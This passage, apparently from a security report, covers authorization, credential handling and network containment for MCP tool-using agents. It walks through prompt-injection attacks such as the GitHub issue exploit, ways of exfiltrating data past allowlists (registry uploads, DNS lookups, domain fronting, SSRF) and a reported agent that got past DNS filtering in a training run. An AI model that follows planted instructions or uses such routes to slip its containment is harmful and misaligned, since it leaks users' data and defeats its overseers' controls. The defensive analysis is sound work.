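A scope usually names only a kind of operation. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes this limitation as the difference between an operator, such as starting a transfer, and an operation, which is the operator together with its arguments. The developer who approved `pulls:write` at 10:08 meant to allow one pull request to one repository from one branch, but the token allows any number of pull requests in any repository where the developer's account can open them.

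Scopes are strings, so the code host could define narrower ones, such as `pulls:write:shop/checkout`. MCP also lets it require different scopes depending on a call's arguments, so `read_file` could need an extra scope for private repositories. Narrow scopes are practical for a few repositories, but each one makes the consent page longer. A branch the agent hasn't created yet may have no name at the time of consent, and to enforce a limit of one pull request, the server would have to count those the agent has already opened.

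OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a client describe a permission as a structured object with details such as the resource and the action. The MCP specification doesn't list it among the standards it builds on. The server can still enforce finer limits at each call, for example by comparing the `repository` argument with a list the developer has set. According to the security guide, it is a mistake to rely on the token's scopes without such checks on the server. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, likewise argue for an authorization decision at each tool call instead of broad trust at the start.

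Sequences of calls are harder to control. The developer might allow the agent to query the customer table and to open pull requests, but not to do one after the other. In the example, these calls go to different servers, and neither server receives the other's calls, so neither can enforce a rule about the pair. The host or a gateway that all the calls pass through could enforce it.

### The GitHub demonstration

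In May 2025 the Swiss security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that a malicious GitHub issue could take over a user's agent with permissions this broad through GitHub's official MCP server and make it leak data from private repositories. In the test, the user had one public and one private repository and worked through Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. The attacker only had to file an issue in the public repository and wait for the agent to read it.

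The agent could reach the private data because it worked with the user's own account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. The attack did not exploit a bug in the server. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) pointed out that GitHub's server provided all three, since the agent could read issues and also submit pull requests. The researchers told the news site DevClass, in *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, that developers could avoid the problem by checking each action before approving it, but they suspected that many users choose to always allow the agent's actions.

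An attack like this can stay within the credential's scope, because the same credential allows the agent to read the private data and publish it. Limiting the credential to the public repository would block access to the private data.

The protocol's July 2026 revision doesn't prevent such an attack either. With a read-only token, the agent's first attempt to write would bring up a consent page, giving the user a chance to notice. But if the token still has write permission from an earlier run, no page appears. MCP lets each server decide whether public and private repositories need different scopes. In May 2026, the NSA was still citing blanket access to GitHub repositories as a cautionary example.

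### Fitting permissions to the task

On their own, agents don't reliably request only the access they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites earlier tests in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Researchers have therefore tried to take this decision away from the agent.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes an agent's permissions from its plan. The system groups an application's tools by the OAuth scopes that cover them, and ranks a scope as broader if it covers more tools. The agent then submits the calls it intends to make. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers all of those calls, and the system asks the user to grant any that are missing. The system keeps the credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the granted permissions.

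The MiniScope evaluation covered ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, using requests written by a language model. Some requests needed one call and others several calls across applications. When language models were asked to choose the minimal permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. Its solver also found six connectors in real use that had more permissions than they needed.

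The solver minimizes permissions for the plan it receives. If an injected comment adds a call to the plan, the solver adds the scope for that call, and the user has to notice the extra permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent can choose among plans that need different resources, so the minimal set for one plan may be larger than another plan would have needed. MiniScope also doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted, so it wouldn't have stopped the GitHub attack once the user had approved reading and writing.

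A task also sometimes has no single smallest set of scopes. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Either of two scopes is sufficient. One covers 286 methods in 10 services, including some that write, while the other is read-only but covers 565 methods in 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the developer is more worried about changes or leaks. Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, and found such ties in 3.2% of Google tasks and roughly 30% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services. Real agents may encounter them more or less often. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

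*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) proposes an authorization server that issues scopes only for tools that fit the user's request. A trusted proxy passes the original request to the server so the agent can't reword it. The paper tests two ways to judge the fit. In one, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task, and the server looks for the available tool whose description is closest in meaning. In the other, a model directly judges whether the requested tool suits the task.

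The researchers tested both methods on part of an existing dataset and on a new one, which they built from tasks for 12 public MCP servers with 10 to 90 tools each. The new dataset included tool requests that didn't fit the task. Matching became less reliable as tasks needed more scopes. The researchers warn that their approach can grant too little access. For example, "fix the bug in issue 412" doesn't mention a pull request, so the matcher might not grant permission to open one. The matcher also relies on the operator's tool descriptions, so a careless or hostile operator could cause wrong matches.

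Neither approach deals with harmful combinations of permitted calls. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses these with a gateway that records what the agent has already done in a session. Before each call, the gateway checks whether it would complete a prohibited combination, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. The gateway also compares each call with a task description fixed before the session starts, and requires human approval for high-impact calls.

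Muruaga tested the gateway on three public collections of attacks. To take the model's own resistance out of the measurement, he assumed that the model had already given in and fed the attack calls straight to the gateway:

| Test | Attacks that succeed without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
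| Agent Security Bench (400 attack tools) | 100% | 15.0% |
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, changing data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system is strongest against data theft, which takes at least two steps. It's much weaker against attacks that need only one permitted call, which make up the 60.4%. The results also depend on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of the data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded. He wrote the rules for each benchmark himself, and a company that has to anticipate unknown attacks may well leave a combination out.

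For issue 412, a rule could prohibit `run_query` followed by `create_pull_request`. But the agent may need both if it has to trace the bug through the database. If the task description authorizes both, the gateway can lift the rule for that pair, but then it wouldn't stop a pull request full of customer records. Of the 18 attacks in AgentDojo that got past the gateway, 14 succeeded because they used the same kind of action as the legitimate task. An attacker can also spread the steps over two sessions, since each session starts with an empty history.

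### Blocked work and consent fatigue

Muruaga also measured how much legitimate work the gateway blocks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway denied every call that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved those calls. The loss varied by test environment, and in the travel tasks simulated approval removed it entirely.

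Approvals take up attention. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of a user working with an agent on Gmail and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. That is less often than prompting for every call, which they say often leads to decision fatigue, but a prompt for every second request may still be too many for a developer to read carefully.

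An agent that starts with few scopes and requests more as it needs them, known as step-up authorization, usually ends up with no more than the workflow requires. Xu compared the permissions acquired this way with the smallest set that would cover the whole workflow, and the two matched in 98.8–99.5% of 23,448 Google workflows. The main drawbacks of step-up are therefore the interruptions and the permissions that remain afterwards.

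Some limits also demand more of a developer's attention than others. A developer can restrict the agent to `shop/checkout` once and never see a prompt about it again, and this restriction would have blocked the GitHub attack. Removing `pulls:write` after every run means a consent page for each run that writes. A developer with ten such runs a day would see ten nearly identical pages and is unlikely to read the tenth carefully.

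The host can reduce this drawback by keeping both tokens from the example. It would use the read-only token by default. When a call needs `pulls:write`, the host would show the developer the repository and the pull request's text before sending the call with the other token. The developer would still be interrupted once per pull request, but would see what the agent is about to publish. This works only if the host chooses the token, because a planted instruction could lead the model to choose the broader one.

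## Secrets held by local servers and by the systems behind a server

The example's other connection is to the local database server, which logs in to the database with a password, so switching between a read-only and a broader token doesn't help secure it. The password has no scopes or audience and usually doesn't expire. Anyone who copies it and can reach the database can log in without going through the agent or the tool server.

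### Why local servers don't use OAuth

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, which introduced OAuth, already included the rule that stdio servers take their credentials from the environment rather than through OAuth.

The OAuth flow starts with an HTTP 401 reply, which stdio can't carry. A token would also protect a stdio server very little. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that the client launches the server and so has full control over its process. A token can't keep the client out, because the client can stop the server and restart it with different settings.

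The password lets the tool server log in to the system behind it, whereas the OAuth tokens described so far control who may call the tool server. The database server would need the password even if its client had signed in through OAuth. Some local servers could get short-lived tokens for the service behind them, but many services don't support OAuth. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many MCP tools therefore ask users for long-lived API keys, which often reach the server through insecure configuration files.

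### The path of a database password

Many hosts read their list of local servers from a JSON file. The developer's entry for the database server might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "database": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "shop-db-server"],
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URL": "postgresql://shop_admin:<password>@db.shop.example/shop"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

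At 10:00 the host reads this file and runs the command as a child process, with `DATABASE_URL` among its environment variables. The server reads the variable and logs in to the database. By then the password is in several places:

| Place | Who can read the password there |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | Programs running under the developer's account, anyone with access to its backups, and everyone who can read the repository if the developer commits the file |
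| Host's memory | The host and its extensions, if they run in the same process |
| Server's environment | The server, every library it loads, programs it starts and, on Linux, other processes under the same account |
| Server's open connection | The server and its libraries |

An agent with shell access can usually read the first and third of these places, because its commands run under the developer's account unless the host sandboxes them. One command prints the configuration file, and on Linux another prints the environment of a running process. The output then enters the model's context, and the model can copy it into any later tool call. An attacker could request this in an injected comment. Secrets can also enter the context without an attacker, since an agent that can't get `run_query` to work may well open the configuration file to find out why.

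Moving the password from the file to the developer's shell profile can expose it to more programs. A host started from that shell inherits the variable and may pass it to every program it launches, including the agent's own shell. The server can also leak the password if a failed login produces an error message containing the full connection address, password included. The server may return that message to the model as a tool result or write it to its error output. The Model Context Protocol stdio transport allows the client to capture error output, so the password can end up in logs.

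The Model Context Protocol security guide recommends launching local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. The sandbox limits what a malicious server can reach, but the server still needs its own password. To keep that password from the agent, the host must also stop the agent's shell from opening the configuration file or inspecting the server's process.

### How common static keys are

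*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 15 October 2025) estimates how open-source servers get their credentials. Skverer works for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for AI agents. His team collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to read each one's README file, which usually contains the installation instructions.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that require credentials | 88% |
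| Servers that use static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Servers that mention credentials of a type the model couldn't identify | 26.4% |
| API keys passed through environment variables | 79% |

The unidentified group is large, but the main result holds because even if all of those servers used OAuth, OAuth's share would be only about 35%. The 79% figure applies only to API keys. The model also had trouble distinguishing environment variables from configuration files, since hosts usually turn one into the other.

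The sample overrepresents popular projects because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query and the team sorted the results by number of stars. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves fewer than 4,000 that did. A README also describes what the author tells users to do, and a careful company may do something else. The figures are a year old and predate the July 2026 revision, though that revision did not change the rule for stdio.

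The pattern comes partly from the protocol's first sample servers. Skverer notes that the GitHub and GitLab samples used personal access tokens and the PostgreSQL sample used a username and password. The official examples have since changed, but thousands of developers had already copied the originals. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* reports that one directory grew from 714 listed servers in January 2025 to 16,098 in July.

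Astrix released a tool with the study, the MCP Secret Wrapper. It fetches the secret from a vault, a service that stores credentials, and starts the server with the secret in its environment. This keeps the secret out of the configuration file, and so out of backups and repositories. The secret is still in the server's environment, where an agent with shell access may be able to read it, although Skverer claims that no exposed secrets then exist on the machine. The wrapper also has to log in to the vault. If that login works for any program under the developer's account, the agent can fetch the secret directly from the vault.

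### Who approves the startup command

The configuration entry that contains the password also contains a command that the host runs with the developer's privileges. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (15 April 2026) calls this a critical flaw in MCP's design. The official software development kits pass the configured command to the operating system without checking whether it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

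OX Security put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* also reported. These numbers measure how widely people use the affected code, and many of those installations may never accept a command from an outsider. The company's tests are stronger evidence, because its researchers executed commands on six live production platforms. They also listed flaws in ten products, three of which had patches at publication.

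Anthropic called the behavior expected and said, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, that the attack wasn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, but left developers responsible for securing their code. The MCP project takes the same position in its current policy. A malicious local server can execute code because the user has chosen to run it, and the project doesn't treat the stdio transport as a sandbox.

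Anthropic's answer assumes that the person who approves the command is also the person whose machine will execute it. This is true of a developer who adds a database server to a desktop editor. OX Security's examples mostly involve someone else:

- LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let visitors enter a server configuration on its settings page without logging in. OX Security found over 915 publicly accessible installations. The attacker supplies the command, and the operator's machine executes it.
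- Letta AI offered only HTTP connections in its interface, but its server also accepted stdio. The researchers changed the connection type in a request and executed a command on the company's production servers.
- In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could edit the configuration file. Planted text made it add a new server, and the editor executed the new command without showing the user the change. OX Security calls this attack "zero-click", although the victim first has to copy a prompt from the attacker's website.

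OX Security also lists Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says that Windsurf was the only editor where the attack required no user interaction. In the others, the user could refuse, which fits Anthropic's argument better.

The protocol's own rules rely on the user to refuse malicious local servers. A client that offers one-click installation of these servers must show the full command and wait for approval. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed this rule and acknowledged that users may still approve malicious commands. The command in the example, `npx -y shop-db-server`, names a package but doesn't show the developer the code that will receive the database password. The rule also covers only one-click installation, so a host whose agent can edit the configuration file should either block those edits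 or ask for approval whenever a command changes.

OX Security asked Anthropic to restrict the kits to a predefined list of commands, or to make developers set a flag with "unsafe" in its name before passing arbitrary ones. The flag would warn developers but wouldn't stop an attack once they had set it. A list has to cover arguments as well as program names. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already allowed only certain programs, but the researchers bypassed the restriction with an `npx` option that runs other commands.

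For a web platform, OX Security's argument that a warning in a policy isn't enough is the stronger one, because so many developers made the same mistake. But changing the kits wouldn't make it safe to run a server from an untrusted source, because an attacker who can publish a convincing package doesn't need an unusual command.

### The server's own account at the back end

Remote servers have their own secrets. After the code-hosting server checks the agent's token, it reads from a database or calls another service using a credential that the developer never sees. If this credential has broad permissions, the token's narrow scopes protect the data only if the server checks every request correctly.

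The internet security and delivery company Akamai used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and how they communicate with their back ends. The protocol leaves each developer to decide how to store the back-end credential and what privileges to give it. The researchers found wide variation in security where they had expected a common baseline. They described flaws in servers for three database products.

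The server for Apache Doris had the most elaborate checks. It verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and validated the query. But it didn't validate the database name, a separate argument that it placed in front of the query. An attacker could put SQL statements in that argument, and the validator examined only the first part of the result. The database then executed the attacker's commands under the server's account. Apache issued a patch in December 2025.

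The server for Apache Pinot accepted HTTP requests without a login and checked only that a query began with `SELECT`. This check doesn't restrict which tables a query reads. In many databases it doesn't prevent writes either, because a second statement can follow the first, or the query can call a function that writes. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, the company that makes the server, added OAuth as an option, but Akamai says the weak query check remains in the code.

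Alibaba's database server had a tool that could reveal table names and structures to anyone who could connect. Alibaba decided not to change it.

In all three cases the attacker reaches the data without learning the database password, because the server logs in on the attacker's behalf. Storing the password more securely would therefore not have prevented this. The damage is limited by what the database account is allowed to do, and Akamai recommends giving it only the access the server needs, along with login checks and validation of every argument. Akamai doesn't report how many of the 300 servers used overly powerful accounts, so the three cases don't show how common these failures are.

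### Keeping the secret with a broker

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secret and makes calls for the agent. With a broker, the developer removes the password from the configuration file, and the database server sends its queries to the broker instead of the database:

1. When the run starts, the host registers a grant with the broker. It might allow this run to read the tables `orders` and `payments` until 10:30.
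2. The model calls `run_query`, and the MCP client passes the call to the database server in the usual way.
3. The server, which has no password, forwards the SQL to the broker.
4. The broker identifies the caller and compares the query with the grant. If they don't match, it refuses.
5. The broker logs in to the database with the password and executes the query.
6. It returns the rows, or an error message without the connection details. The model sees only this result.

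Some designs require approval for each operation. In one of these, Zhou and Zhang's SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of the operation. A custodian holds the credential and executes only an operation that matches the description. If planted text changes the query after approval, the approval no longer covers it.

A broker protects the password only if the agent can't get around it. The broker has to run under a different user account or on a different machine, since otherwise the agent's shell might read the password from the broker's files or process. No copy of the password can remain in the old configuration file. The agent's shell may also be able to bypass the tool server and contact the broker directly, so the broker has to check the grant itself rather than rely on the server.

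If these conditions hold, an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the password and log in later from another computer. The company can also change the password in one place. A running server that gets its password from an environment variable keeps using the old one until someone restarts it.

The agent can still misuse a password that only the broker holds. If the grant also covers the customer table, the broker returns customer records even when a planted comment prompted the query, and it cannot control what the agent does with them. The broker also has to determine from the SQL what a query will do, which the checks in the Doris and Pinot servers failed to do. Because the broker may hold the secrets for many servers, a break-in there is worse than a break-in at one of them.

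### Applying this to `run_query`

The configuration above uses the account `shop_admin`, which can change anything in the shop's database. To trace a checkout bug, the agent only needs to read a few tables. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can create an account for this with two commands:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '<held by the broker>';
GRANT SELECT ON orders, payments TO agent_reader;
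```

The broker then logs in as `agent_reader`, and the database applies the account's permissions to each operation as it executes it. A mistake in the broker's reading of the SQL no longer gives the agent write access to the tables. The two accounts compare as follows:

| What the agent tries | With `shop_admin` | With `agent_reader` |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order that triggered the bug | Allowed | Allowed |
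| Change live orders to test a hypothesis | Allowed | Refused |
| Copy the customer table | Allowed | Refused |
| Copy every row of `payments` | Allowed | Allowed |

The read-only account would prevent the same damage even without a broker. An agent that found the password in the configuration file could log in directly, but it would get only the access in the last column. For a developer with time for only one of the two changes, the account is the better choice because it also limits the damage from the agent's mistakes and from flaws in the tool server.

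The administrator still has to check for exceptions. PostgreSQL functions can run with their owner's permissions, and by default every account may call a new function. If such a function changes orders, `agent_reader` can change them by calling it. A large read-only query can also slow down the live shop, so the broker should cancel queries that take too long or send them to a copy of the database.

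The risk in the last row of the table is harder to fix, because the agent can read all the payments and put them in a pull request at 10:08. The administrator can reduce this risk with a view, which is a stored query that the agent can read like a table. The view can leave out names and card details or include only recent orders. But if the bug appears only with real customer details, the developer has to give the agent access to them or investigate that part without the agent.

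## Which hosts the agent and its servers can reach

A narrow database account limits which rows the agent can read, but network access determines where those rows can go. If the agent's shell can connect to any website, a planted comment can get the agent to upload the `payments` table to one without a consent page appearing.

### Four network paths

A run can send traffic along four paths, and different people control them:

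| Path | In the example | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's shell to the internet | `npm install` downloads packages for the tests | The developer, with a sandbox around the shell |
| MCP client to a remote tool server | The client sends `get_issue` to `mcp.code.example` | The developer or the company, with a proxy or gateway |
| Local server to its back end | The database server sends SQL to the broker | The developer or the company, with a container or firewall around the server |
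| Remote server to any address it chooses | The code-hosting server fetches an image that an issue links to | The server's operator |

Blocking one network path to a host leaves the others open. Suppose a sandbox keeps the agent's shell from reaching `files.example`. The database server runs outside that sandbox, and the code-hosting server runs on someone else's machines, so either may still be able to connect to the site.

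The second path doesn't always start on the developer's machine. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, some MCP connections in the company's service for building agents start in the customer's environment, but connections to remote servers start from OpenAI's systems. That traffic never passes through the customer's firewall, so the customer's network rules have no effect on it.

### What a sandbox around the shell covers

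Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can run shell commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Both sandboxes cover only the first path.

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. Local MCP servers run outside it with the developer's full access, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit where the database server can connect. Codex's permission profiles likewise govern sandboxed commands, while MCP servers "use their own controls", according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. One of these controls is an approval prompt, which Codex always shows before calling a tool whose annotations mark it as destructive. But the server's operator writes those annotations, and a malicious operator can leave them out.

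The sandboxes differ in their defaults, as Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe them:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Shell sandbox at installation | Off | On, without network access |
| Hosts that commands can reach once the sandbox allows networking | Only those the user has allowed | All, unless the user also sets domain rules |
| Allowed name that resolves to a private address such as 10.0.0.5 | Connects | Refuses |
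| Sandbox can't start or can't enforce the policy | Runs the command without a sandbox, unless the user has changed this setting | Refuses to run the command |

Codex's default network settings are stricter than Claude Code's. But a developer who turns on Codex's network access to install one package, without setting domain rules, has less protection than one who has turned on Claude Code's sandbox.

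When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the model sees the name of the host and may retry the command outside the sandbox. In the ordinary mode, the developer gets a prompt before the retry. However, a permission rule that allows all `curl` commands also approves the retry, which lets `curl` bypass the domain list. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns the retry off.

Claude Code's own page-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. If a developer permanently allows this tool to read pages from a domain, Claude Code also lets sandboxed commands connect to that domain. Permission to read a site's documentation therefore lets the shell send data to that site. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to text that an attacker has just planted.

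A network block in the operating system is more dependable than a list of forbidden commands such as `curl`, because it applies however the agent words the command. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. There is little research on network controls. Only one of the 39 papers is about outgoing traffic, and it deals with messages between agents.

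Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox to cover the client and the local servers too. The outer boundary then has to allow every host that any of these programs needs, so it's worth keeping the inner sandbox, which can limit the shell to fewer hosts.

### How an egress proxy works

Both products can send the shell's traffic through an egress proxy, a relay that refuses destinations outside policy. For `npm install`, a well-designed proxy works like this:

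1. The sandbox removes every other route. On Linux, Claude Code runs the command in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the outside. On macOS, the system's sandbox framework blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. The `npm` program reads the proxy's address from its environment variables and asks for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443.
3. The proxy compares the host and port with the allowlist. If no rule matches, it refuses.
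4. The proxy looks up the name's IP address. It refuses addresses on the same machine or a private network unless the policy makes an exception.
5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked and doesn't look the name up again. This is called pinning.
6. It logs the time, the program, the host, the address and the decision, and then passes the encrypted data back and forth.

The first step makes the proxy mandatory. A program can ignore environment variables, but then it can't connect at all. Anthropic lists most database drivers and plain `ssh` among the programs that ignore them. In the example, an agent that finds the old `shop_admin` password in a configuration file therefore can't use an ordinary database driver from the shell to log in. A test suite that needs its own database may fail for the same reason, and the developer will be tempted to exempt it from the sandbox.

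Pinning prevents DNS rebinding, an attack in which a domain's owner returns a harmless address for the check and then an internal address for the connection. OpenAI describes Codex's address check as "best-effort" and acknowledges that the check doesn't pin addresses. If hostile name servers are a concern, OpenAI advises also enforcing the limits at a lower network layer.

Claude Code can check a request against the domain list and then forward it through a company's existing proxy. It skips the address check in that case because the corporate proxy looks up the domain's address, so that proxy has to block internal addresses itself.

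### An allowlist for issue 412

The agent needs few hosts to fix the bug. These rules would open at 10:00 and close at 10:12, and the proxy would refuse everything else:

| Program | Allowed host and port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Host application | `api.model.example:443` | Run the language model |
| Host application, including its MCP clients | `mcp.code.example:443` | Call the code-hosting server |
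| Host application, including its MCP clients | `auth.code.example:443` | Get the first token and the broader one at 10:08 |
| Database server | `broker.shop.example:8443`, only at 10.20.0.15 | Run `run_query` |
| Agent's shell | `registry.npmjs.org:443` | Install packages for the tests |

The broker is on the company's internal network, so the rule for it includes an exception for one private address. The proxy also has to identify which program sent each request, for example by giving each program its own port and credential. If all the programs shared one list of allowed hosts, the agent's shell could contact the broker without going through the database server.

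No rule allows the shell to reach the code host, so `create_pull_request` has to upload the changed code itself. No rule allows the database server to reach the package registry, but its configured command, `npx -y shop-db-server`, may try to download the package at startup, so the developer should install a reviewed version beforehand.

In Codex, the shell's part of the policy could look like this:

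```toml
default_permissions = "issue-412"

[permissions.issue-412]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.issue-412.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.issue-412.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

This rule is narrower than one for `*.npmjs.org`, which would admit every subdomain. It doesn't limit the port, because Codex removes port numbers from these patterns. In Claude Code, an entry can include a port, and an entry without one allows every port.

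Neither product's domain rules have a start or end time. When a developer approves a new host in Claude Code, the approval lasts for the session or, with "don't ask again", for future sessions too. One session can include several runs, so the company would need a small program that installs the rules when a run starts and removes them when it stops. At 10:12 the proxy should also close any open connections, because it checks the list only when a connection begins.

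Claude Code has a narrower mechanism in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the developer. The agent's model lists the hosts a command needs, and the second model evaluates the list together with the command. An approved list applies only while that command runs. A planted instruction can still influence which hosts the agent's model requests, and the second model has to detect this. A developer who wants a fixed list can turn on the `strictAllowlist` setting, which makes Claude Code refuse these requests.

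OpenAI says it runs Codex internally under a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can download dependencies before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. The same order would suit issue 412. If the developer installs the packages before 10:00, the allowlist no longer needs its last row, and the shell needs no network access.

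### Ways around the allowlist

Suppose the registry rule stays in place and a comment under the issue tells the agent to send out rows from `payments`. The result depends on the method:

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Upload the rows from the shell to `files.example` | Blocked, because no rule covers the host |
| Look up a host name that contains the rows | Blocked if the proxy checks names before it resolves them |
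| Follow a redirect from the registry to another site | Blocked, because the new connection has to pass the same check |
| Publish the rows to the registry as a package | Allowed |
| Put the rows in the pull request | Allowed |
| Ask a remote server to fetch an address that contains the rows | Allowed if the server has a tool for this |

The first attempt resembles an example that Willison quotes from OpenAI's documentation. In that example, a bug report asks the agent to run a script that sends the latest commit to a public test site. The allowlist blocks this, but an attacker who knows which hosts developers usually allow can have the script send the commit to one of those instead.

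The registry is well suited to sending data out because it accepts uploads at the same address it uses for downloads. The planted text can include a token for the attacker's own registry account, so the upload doesn't require any of the developer's credentials. OpenAI advises allowing only the necessary domains and methods. A proxy that allows downloads but blocks uploads would stop the package upload, although short pieces of data can still leave in the address of a download request. A company can also run its own read-only copy of the registry.

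Shared domains have the same weakness. Anthropic and Docker, which offers agent sandboxes based on small virtual machines, both warn that a rule allowing `github.com` can let data out. The rule covers every account on the site, including an attacker's.

A proxy can limit requests to certain methods or accounts only if it can read them, and most web traffic is encrypted. By default, neither Claude Code's proxy nor Docker's inspects encrypted contents, so both rely on the host name the program gives when it asks for a connection. A program can exploit this through domain fronting, in which it asks to connect to an allowed site, then names a different site on the same servers inside the encrypted request. Some hosting companies refuse such requests, but a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't detect them.

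The alternative is a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything the programs send, including credentials. Claude Code has an experimental decryption setting that lets the proxy insert credentials much as a broker does, but it doesn't filter the contents. Developers can supply their own proxy to do that. Claude Code then stops applying its domain list and address check to traffic sent to that proxy, so the proxy has to do both. Even a proxy that reads everything may miss customer records if the agent has compressed or encoded them first.

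Name lookups can also carry data. If a program asks for the address of `card-4417.attacker.example`, the query reaches the attacker's name server, and the attacker can read `card-4417` without the program connecting to a website. Claude Code's proxy avoids this by checking a name against the list before resolving it, and the sandbox blocks the program from sending lookups of its own. Filtering lookups isn't enough to contain an agent, because a program may be able to connect directly to a numerical address. In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

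The last two rows of the table involve hosts that the run needs. The company's proxy sees an encrypted connection to `mcp.code.example`, which it has to allow. If the server offers a tool that imports files from any web address, the planted comment can include an instruction to import `https://attacker.example/?d=` followed by the stolen rows. If the agent complies, the server contacts the attacker's site over its own network. The company can't block that connection, but it can prevent it by blocking the tool.

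### Addresses that a tool server supplies

The MCP client also sends requests to addresses that other people choose. This makes it a target for server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a program to send a request somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as a machine inside a company's network.

According to the Model Context Protocol security guide, a hostile tool server can use the OAuth discovery described earlier to make the client request an internal address. The server can put that address in its 401 reply, in the list of authorization servers in its metadata, or in the endpoints of an authorization server it controls. The client's checks on `resource` and the issuer don't prevent the request, because the client has to fetch each document before it can check its contents.

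The consequences depend on where the client runs. On a cloud machine, the address 169.254.169.254 usually leads to a metadata service that can return the machine's credentials. The reply isn't valid OAuth metadata, so the client stops with an error. If the client then sends the error details to the tool server, the attacker gets the credentials. An attacker can also learn which internal machines exist by comparing error messages. The token request is a POST, so it may change something on an internal service even if the attacker never sees the reply.

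The guide requires clients that run on servers to consider these risks, and recommends several defences:

- Accept only HTTPS addresses, except on the developer's own machine during development. This excludes metadata services and internal pages that use plain HTTP.
- Refuse private and reserved IP ranges. Developers should use an established library for this, because attackers can write the same address in octal, hexadecimal or IPv6 form to get past a homemade check.
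- Apply both rules again to every redirect. A client that checks only the first address can follow an innocent link to an internal one.
- Pin the address between the check and the request.
- Send the requests through an egress proxy that blocks internal destinations. The guide suggests Smokescreen, an open-source proxy from the payments company Stripe.

The client's developer has to implement the first four and apply them to every request. The proxy also catches requests that the developer forgot to check. Under the allowlist for issue 412, the client can reach only one authorization server, `auth.code.example`, so it can't follow a document that points anywhere else. But someone has to know that name before the first connection, which discovery was meant to make unnecessary. A company whose own authorization server has a private address also needs an exception to the second rule.

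Authorization servers face the same attack because they fetch client metadata documents from URLs that unknown clients supply. A malicious client can supply the address of an internal administration page, so the server's operator needs the same defences.

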